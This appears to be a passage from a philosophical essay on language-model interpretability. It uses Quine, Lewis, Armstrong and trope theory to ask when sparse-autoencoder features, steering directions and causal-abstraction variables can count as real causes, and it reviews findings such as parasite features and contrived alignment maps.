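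In more recent work, Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were part of the problem, so they labelled autoencoder entries by matching them to the tags that people had put on their posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. With these labels, steering came close to the level that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a method of retraining a model that takes little compute. They also used the output score to select entries, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Entries chosen only because they fired on posts about a topic mostly steered the model towards that topic too, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since correlation doesn't guarantee causation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), however, reports experiments on several models and types of autoencoder, and stresses the gap between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for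 steering.

So firing and steering seem to go together more often than Arad and colleagues' results suggest, at least when the labels are good. But someone who believes in properties needs only one pair like u and v to make the argument.

### Sugar lumps and fixed functions

In *Word and Object*, Quine gives a reason to be careful with counterfactual sentences. We use such sentences when we say that u and v differ because the model *would* predict a French word if we added u, and wouldn't if we added v. Quine adapts a pair of examples from Nelson Goodman. "If Caesar were in command, he would use the atom bomb" and "If Caesar were in command, he would use catapults" can each seem right, depending on whether we imagine Caesar with our weapons or his own, and the sentence doesn't specify which. Quine concludes that there is no satisfactory general way to restate sentences of this form.

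Quine is more hopeful about words like "soluble". To call a lump of sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if it were in water, but we have a theory of what makes things dissolve, so we can restate "x is soluble" as "there is a y such that x and y are alike in molecular structure, and y dissolves". The new sentence is about lumps that actually dissolve at some time, and doesn't contain the word "would". Quine thinks it was reasonable for people to call things soluble long before they knew any chemistry, because they already believed that some hidden trait of the substance made it dissolve.

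This treatment suits a trained network even better than it suits sugar, because the network's weights stay fixed while it runs and anyone with a copy of the file can read their exact values. If we hold the prompt and the rest of the run constant, the model's probabilities for the next word are a function of the activation we are changing. "If we had added u at t4, the score would have been 2" then becomes "the function 4x − 2 has the value 2 at the pair (1, 0)". This is a statement of arithmetic, and it is true whether or not anyone adds u.

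The same goes for generalisations. For every pair of numbers (x, y), adding v gives (x, y + 1), and the score is still 4x − 2. Adding u gives (x + 1, y), and the score is 4(x + 1) − 2, which is 4 more than before. The function for a real language model is too long to write on one line, but a computer can calculate its value at any activation we choose. The variables in such claims range over numbers, lists of numbers and perhaps functions, all of which Quine accepted.

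This is the strongest reply available to a follower of Quine, and it also solves the puzzle about u and v. They fire at the same positions among the four we looked at, but not at the same activations in the whole space. The class of activations where u fires contains every pair whose first number is above 0.5, and the class for v contains every pair whose second number is above 0.5. The pair (1, 0) is in the first class but not the second, so the classes are different by Quine's own rule. To distinguish the class of animals with hearts from the class of animals with kidneys, we would have to find an animal with a heart and no kidneys. But (1, 0) is a pair of numbers, so anyone who accepts that numbers exist already accepts that it does.

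For sparse autoencoders, the reply must also distinguish a dictionary entry's reading side from its writing side. Suppose that two entries both have u as their reading side, but one has u as its writing side and the other has v. They fire at exactly the same activations. Yet if we fix the strength of the first at 1 when the activation is (0, 0), the model predicts a French word, and if we do the same with the second, it doesn't. So we can't tell the entries apart by the class of activations at which they fire. We have to treat an entry as the ordered pair (reading side, writing side) or else say which side a claim is about, and we don't need properties to do either.

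### Outside the normal range

The two numbers are equal at all four of the toy model's positions, and u and v fire differently only where the numbers are unequal. So the reply distinguishes u from v by activations that none of our texts produced. Removing u at t1 has the same drawback, since it gives (0, 2), where the numbers are unequal.

This does no harm in the toy model, where we know the whole function. In a real network, a large push may have a quite different effect from a small one, and researchers often use large pushes. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge entry also fired, though more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that by Anthropic's own scoring, the median text on which the entry fires is irrelevant to the bridge, and compares the label to calling water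 "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on behaviour, so it is encouraging that the label fits those. Both may be right. Setting the entry to ten times its maximum made the model write about the bridge, but we learn little from that experiment about what the entry contributes at its usual strengths.

The range of usable strengths can also be narrow. *the eiffel tower llama* imitated the bridge demonstration with an open model. Steering worked best when the push was about half the size of the layer's typical activation, and it was hard to find one strength that suited every prompt. Setting the feature to a fixed value worked better than adding to it, although Wu and colleagues had found otherwise for Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage". Stronger pushes made the model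 worse at following instructions with every method that Wu and colleagues tested.

A follower of Quine can respond by restricting the generalisation from "for every activation x" to "for every activation x that some text produces, and every strength n up to the highest that any text produces". The restricted claim still avoids "would", because a text is a finite sequence of tokens, and we can treat sequences that nobody has written as mathematical objects, just as we treat numbers that nobody has written down. But there are far too many sequences to check, and nearly all of them are gibberish. To say what the model does on ordinary text, a researcher has to specify a collection of texts and accept that the claim might fail outside it.

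Transplanting an activation from another run is safer in one respect, because the model did produce that activation. But it may never have occurred with the other activations in the new run, so the combination can still be unusual.

The reply also depends on how the writer describes the change. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the average effect of an intervention from a claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt, which they consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the change is specified in numbers, since we can run the same prompt again with the same random choices and add u, but it seems right when the change is described in words. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" doesn't specify an activation. Many activations might fit the description, and the model might refuse with some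 and comply with others. "The model would not lie if training had never produced this feature" is even less definite, because it concerns a different network without specifying which one, and so raises the same problem as the example of Caesar and the catapults.

### Variables in a causal model

Researchers often summarise their interventions in a causal model, which is a set of quantities with an equation for each one that depends on others. The quantities are called variables, but not in Quine's sense. A simple model of the Dallas question has three variables: C is the city in the prompt, S is the state that contains C, and A, the answer, is the capital of S. We represent the swap by deleting the equation for S and setting S to California. A then becomes Sacramento, although C is still Dallas.

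S works like Quine's "length-in-miles", which pairs an island with a number, except that S pairs a run of the model with a state. The last equation means that for every run x and every American state y, if y is the S-value of x, then the model's answer in x is the capital of y. Only x and y are bound variables, so anyone who accepts the equation has to accept that there are runs and states, but not that there is a property of being Texan. S need not be an extra thing either, because "is the S-value of" is a predicate that relates states to runs.

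A writer takes on more commitments by saying that *there is* a variable in the network that mediates between the city and the answer. This claim quantifies over causal variables, and the simplest choice is to treat these as functions from runs to values. Quine could accept functions, but there are so many that the claim may be too easy to satisfy unless the writer restricts which ones count.

Joshi and colleagues draw on causal representation learning. Researchers in this field assume that hidden variables which people can interpret, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, give rise to the data, and they study when those variables can be recovered. Read literally, this assumption commits anyone who makes it to the existence of these variables. But Joshi and colleagues say that the conditions for recovering a variable are about what we can find out, "not about what entities exist". For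 example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them.

They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and we can tell them apart only with a magnet. "Magnetised" is a predicate much like "soluble". It is true of a filing because of the filing's inner structure, and we need the right intervention to find out which filing it is true of. Similarly, we can't separate u from v by reading the four positions of the toy model, but we can by adding them at t4.

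Interventions can also show that a causal model has too few variables. A causal model of the Dallas question with a single variable S for the state predicts the answer "Sacramento" whenever we set S to California. In Gemma-3-4B, the swap had that effect at the word "Dallas", but at another point it made Gemma name a state. A better causal model needs at least two variables, one for each place in the network where information about the state has a different effect. A writer who reports that "setting the state to California changes the answer to Sacramento" should therefore also say which layer and word the researchers changed.

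## Choosing which descriptions may count as causes

A follower of Quine can describe an intervention's effects in terms of events, numbers and classes of activations, without mentioning properties. But every collection of activations, however arbitrary, forms a class, and this makes some causal claims about features too easy to make.

For any language model that can write French, we can choose a layer, hold the rest of the run fixed, and define "the French feature" as membership in the class of all activations at that layer that would lead the model to write a French word next. Moving an activation into the class makes the model write French, and moving it out stops the model from doing so. This feature does cause French, but nobody had to look inside the model to discover that. In the toy model, the class contains the activations where u fires, but in a real model it could have any shape.

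Quine pointed out a similar problem in a 1969 essay, *Natural Kinds*. Suppose we say that kicking over a lamp in a barn caused the Great Chicago Fire because the kick and the fire belong to two classes of events, and every event in the first class is followed by one in the second. A sneeze in Boston just before the fire would pass the same test, because we could put the sneeze in a class by itself and the fire in another. Quine blamed the "promiscuity of sets" and concluded that causes and effects have to belong to more select classes, which he called kinds. We then have to decide which classes are kinds, and interpretability researchers have recently run into a mathematical version of this question.

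### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. If one pair is two squares and the other is two stars, the answer is "yes", because the objects match within each pair. The answer is also "yes" for a square and a circle in one pair and a star and a moon in the other, because the objects differ within each pair. For two squares in one pair and a star and a moon in the other, the answer is "no", because only the squares match.

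A simple algorithm for this task has a variable L for whether the left pair matches and a variable R for whether the right pair does, and it answers "yes" if L and R agree. To test whether a network works this way, we can swap part of its activation between two runs. Suppose the network is given two squares on the left and a star and a moon on the right, and we replace L in the algorithm with its value from a run in which the left pair didn't match. The algorithm now treats both pairs as mismatched and answers "yes". If swapping some part of the network's activation gives the same answer as swapping L, for every choice of two runs, then that part matches L. When the whole algorithm passes such tests, researchers call it a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends this framework as a common language for interpretability.

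Researchers can also swap parts of an activation that are not groups of units. They often start by applying an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activation into a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some of the new numbers and then apply the function in reverse. If the map is a rotation, this swaps the components of the activation along certain directions. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained on the matching task in which researchers could not find groups of units for L and R, but found both variables after a rotation.

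### Any algorithm, any network

Rotations are a small part of the reversible functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow all reversible functions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of practically any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that we could list all the possible inputs one by one (as we could with texts), that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that produces it. The network also has to be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

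A swap produces a list with some numbers from one run and some from another, a combination that normally no input would have produced. This makes the theorem less surprising, because we are free to choose which activation the map turns that list back into. We can design the map so that each part of the list identifies the input it came from. The map can then compute what the algorithm would answer and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. Interventions can't reveal that the map is doing the algorithm's computation, because the map defines what counts as changing L.

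Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models on completing stories such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the story names the giver first or second. With small neural networks as alignment maps, the swaps worked 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which had not been trained on any English. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map worked almost perfectly from the start of training.

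Rotations gave more believable results. They came close to perfect only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the variable is encoded linearly, but admit that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Another weakness of the flexible maps was that swaps mostly failed when the test stories used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

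### Too many explanations

Even simple maps can allow more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and they found 85 that could do the task alone. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

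These matches used groups of units, without rotations or more complicated maps, so banning complicated maps wouldn't have removed them. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models because they learn many tasks. But nobody can check every subnetwork of a language model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where each variable is in the network.

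The philosophical precedent is a dispute that began in 1927, when Bertrand Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the external world. We know that its parts stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what those relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Suppose someone tells us that some relation arranges four people in a sequence, as a queue does. We can list the four people in any order and form the class of pairs in which the first person is listed before the second. That class is a relation of the required kind, whoever the people are, so we have learned only that there are four of them. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman charged that Russell's claim is either trivial or false, and hardly anyone noticed the objection until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived it in 1985.

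Russell could have answered that he meant only the important relations, but Newman thought it much harder to defend a distinction between important and trivial relations than one between real and fictitious ones. The claim that some variable in this network behaves like L is open to the same objection if any function of the activations can count as a variable. Quine's followers are especially vulnerable to it, because they treat relations and functions as classes and accept classes freely.

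### What the restriction to directions asserts

In practice, researchers consider only some of the candidate descriptions, usually directions or, as in a sparse autoencoder, sparse sums of directions. This restriction could reflect a claim that networks store and use variables along directions. It could also be a rule for choosing between explanations, like preferring a straight line when several curves fit the same data. An experiment could refute the claim, but not the rule.

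There is reason to expect the claim to be at least roughly true, because each layer of a language model begins, after some rescaling, by taking dot products with the activation it receives. A variable that lies along a direction is therefore available to the next layer in one step. But layers also contain nonlinear steps, so a network need not store everything this way.

The evidence is mixed. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to locate variables in tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and grammar, and in 2025 they knew of no large pretrained language model that encoded a causal variable nonlinearly. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues wrote that evidence for nonlinear encoding is growing. Part of the disagreement is over the word "linear". Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.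 Geiger and colleagues count such features as linear, though they need more than one dimension, because a circle lies in a plane and we can swap the whole plane. But one of the papers that Sutter and colleagues cite as evidence for nonlinear encoding reports a similar finding, that models represent numbers along a kind of coil.

A clearer exception comes from small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its length encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. When a symbol occurs twice, the network stores both places along the same line, so we can't change just one of them by swapping directions.

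Sometimes the choice of predicate determines whether an encoding looks linear. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and they needed a nonlinear probe to read off which squares were black and which were white. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough for the same network if they asked which squares belonged to the player about to move ("mine") and which to the opponent ("theirs"). Black and white alternate turns, so a direction for "mine" corresponds to black on half the turns and white on the rest.

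The restriction to directions may also allow too many descriptions to count as causes. In an example adapted from Sutter and colleagues' 2026 paper, a model's activation has two numbers. The model writes "are" if the first number is above zero and "is" otherwise. The second number records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and the model never uses it. "The man" produces (−1, −2) and "the woman" produces (−1, 2), so both get "is". Suppose we replace the man's component along the diagonal, the direction that points equally along both numbers, with the woman's. This adds (2, 2) to the man's activation, giving (1, 0), and the model writes "are". The diagonal combines a direction that only records gender with one that only affects verbs, so the replacement makes it look as though the model has a feature that makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman. Sutter and colleagues call the result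 a parasite feature.

Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found one in Llama 3.1 8B that someone might well have believed was real. An earlier benchmark had included the hypothesis that models contain a variable for carrying a one, as we do when we add 27 and 64 because the units come to more than 9. Researchers had failed to find this variable in Llama using rotations. The more flexible maps seemed to succeed, since replacing the variable's value with one from a sum without a carry could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions where the maps had located the variable, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the feature, though not proof, because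 language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Sparsity isn't a reliable filter either. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. So researchers have to explain further why some descriptions of an activation are better than others. Philosophers have proposed several general answers, which we can compare by applying them to one result. When Chou and colleagues strengthened a feature in Gemma-2-9B, the model continued an English sentence in French.

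### Universals and tropes

Armstrong thought that most predicates don't correspond to a universal, and that we have to learn from science which universals exist. He argued for universals from causation. A stone breaks a window because of its mass, not because it belongs to the class of heavy things, since most members are far away and have no effect on the window. So, he argued, its mass must be something about the stone itself. On this view, the intervention on Gemma worked because it gave the activation a universal that the laws connect with writing French. An arbitrary class of activations has no corresponding universal and can't be a cause in this sense.

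A follower of Quine can agree that the other heavy things are irrelevant. The window broke because the stone was heavy, and the word "heavy" can be true of the stone without naming anything. The main problem with Armstrong's answer, besides the extra entities, is that we don't know which universals a network has. Mass and charge are good candidates, but a strength along one direction in one layer of Gemma is much less likely. If only the universals of physics count, the real causes are voltages in a chip, and no claim about French features identifies a cause. If others count too, we need some way to recognise them. Evidence for or against linear features wouldn't help, because Armstrong could accept a universal for a circle as easily as one for a line. Where two algorithms fit a network equally well under every swap, as in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, he would have to say that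 at most one of them describes the real causes, though we couldn't tell which from the swaps.

Other philosophers, including D. C. Williams and Keith Campbell, believe in particular instances of properties, which they call tropes. The redness of one rose is a different trope from the redness of another. Tropes are plausible causes. If I burn my hand on a stove, the stove's heat burns me and its colour doesn't, though both belong to the same stove. In Gemma's case, the cause would be the increased strength along the feature's direction at a certain position in a certain run. This strength exists at a definite time and place and is distinct from the activation's length, so a believer in tropes can say which of the two mattered.

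But researchers also want to say that the same change works in other runs, and tropes are never shared between runs. So we have to add that the tropes in different runs resemble each other, and most trope theorists treat resemblance as basic. We also have to deny that an activation has a trope for every class it belongs to, since otherwise the arbitrary French feature would count as a trope again.

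### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis accepted a property for every class, including classes with merely possible members, but held that only a small minority of them are natural. Natural properties make things genuinely similar and figure in the laws of nature. In an argument closely resembling Newman's, Hilary Putnam had claimed that almost any theory comes out true if its words can refer to whatever classes we like. Lewis replied that natural properties are better candidates for what our words refer to. He left open whether universals or tropes explain naturalness or whether we should take it as basic.

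Geiger and colleagues mention naturalness as one way to exclude contrived maps. They note that someone who values explanations only because they let us control things would have no reason to require it, since the contrived maps provide perfect control in principle. Lewis's followers would have to say that explanation involves more than control. They would describe what happened to Gemma as a change in a fairly natural property, and the arbitrary class as much less natural.

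This comparison is harder to support than it seems. For Lewis, a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Specifying a direction in Gemma-2-9B takes 3,584 numbers, while specifying a single unit takes only its index. By this measure, units should be more natural than directions, yet researchers have largely given up on interpreting single units. Lewis's followers could say that a direction is natural for a network if the next layer can use it in one step. That seems a better standard, but then the structure of the network determines which properties count, and calling them "natural" adds little.

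### Similarity and simplicity

Quine's own answer in *Natural Kinds* requires no new objects. He starts from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Quine's explanation is that green things are more similar to each other than grue things are. He couldn't define "similar" in logical terms, but he thought we are born with a sense of similarity that natural selection has made fairly reliable. As a science develops, it replaces this sense with definite standards, such as having the same chemical composition. He regarded it as a sign of maturity when a branch of science no longer needs a general notion of similarity.

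This adds to our ideology instead of our ontology, since we need an extra predicate, "similar" or perhaps "simple", that we can't yet explain. What happened to Gemma is then one case of a generalisation about similar changes. If we raise the strength along this direction in other runs, the model usually writes French too. The arbitrary class supports a generalisation without exceptions, but its members may have nothing in common beyond leading to French.

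For a trained network, "simple" can be defined as, for example, "available to the next layer through one dot product". This gives a good reply to the objection that simplicity depends on how we describe activations. Someone who always used the new list of numbers from a complicated alignment map would consider a swap in that list simple and a swap of directions complicated, just as someone who grew up with "grue" might find "green" complicated. But the next layer multiplies its weights by the original numbers, not the numbers in the new list, and we can check this in the model's file. Quine hoped for this sort of replacement, which Goodman's emerald example doesn't provide.

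This definition excludes the most contrived maps but not parasite features, since a diagonal direction is as simple as any other. Sutter and colleagues (2026) suggest a further test, which compares the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two can coincide for ordinary subject-verb agreement, but they were at right angles in both parasitic cases. A follower of Quine could add this test to the definition, which would then be longer but still contain only predicates that researchers can check. However, the test may also exclude some real features, such as positions in a sequence that a network stores as lengths.

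### Choosing by purpose

Williams and colleagues would have researchers choose descriptions to suit their purposes. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often takes several models, each suited to a different aim. Someone who wants Gemma to write French has good reason to describe the intervention as turning up the French feature. An engineer looking for a fault in the chip would describe the same change in terms of voltages. On Davidson's view both descriptions are of the same event, so pluralists needn't say that the cause itself depends on anyone's purpose.

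Geiger and colleagues reach a similar position by a different route. They accept even a contrived map as showing that a network implements an algorithm, but deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a model will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as understand the behaviour we have already observed, and a contrived map seldom helps us predict new behaviour. Geiger and colleagues describe research by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate the variables a model relied on and could then better predict whether it would get variants of a task right. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers should still be able to do so when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

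For this purpose, the flexible maps for the Pythia models are poor explanations because they failed on new names. We can conclude this without asking whether their variables are natural. The pluralist can also accept that a network fits several algorithms, and that "mine" and "theirs" are simply more useful predicates than "black" and "white" for describing the Othello network.

Relying on purpose becomes a problem when the purpose is too narrow. A company that only wants to control a model on a fixed set of prompts has no reason to reject a contrived map, and may sincerely report that it has found the deception feature. An auditor who wants to know about other prompts should reject that report. But the auditor has to decide which other prompts belong to the same task, and seems to need a standard of similarity to decide. Purpose therefore helps us choose which similarities to look for, but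 doesn't entirely replace Quine's answer.

### What steering can decide

A believer in universals, a trope theorist, a follower of Lewis, a follower of Quine and a pluralist would all expect Gemma to write French when Chou and colleagues amplified the feature. If nothing had happened, each could have accepted that too, by saying that the direction was not the right universal, not a natural property or not a useful description. They could also accept either finding about linearity. If researchers discovered that most features are curved, all five would change their minds about which features exist, but not about what a feature is.

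Dictionaries trained from different starting points agree only in part, but even if every autoencoder found the same features, that wouldn't settle whether the features are natural. A follower of Lewis could say that the autoencoders agree because the features are natural, while a follower of Quine would explain the agreement by the network's weights, which favour certain directions whether or not those directions correspond to properties. In *Ontic questions*, his notes for a seminar on properties, Sider summarises Quine's complaint by calling universals "idle wheels". The complaint seems fair here, at least as far as experiments go. Armstrong's defenders would say that universals are supposed to explain why there are regularities to find, not to predict experiments.

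However, experiments can decide between descriptions, and the useful ones do more than show that steering works. Researchers can run the same search on a model with random weights, test the result on names or topics that the search never used, and remove the feature to see whether the model can still do the task. A report might read: "We searched only rotations of layer 20. Swapping the direction we found changed the answer in 90% of stories with new names, the same search found nothing in an untrained copy of the model, and removing the direction reduced accuracy from 99% to 60%." The claim must include the restriction to rotations, because without it, "there is a variable that changes the answer" would be true of almost any network.
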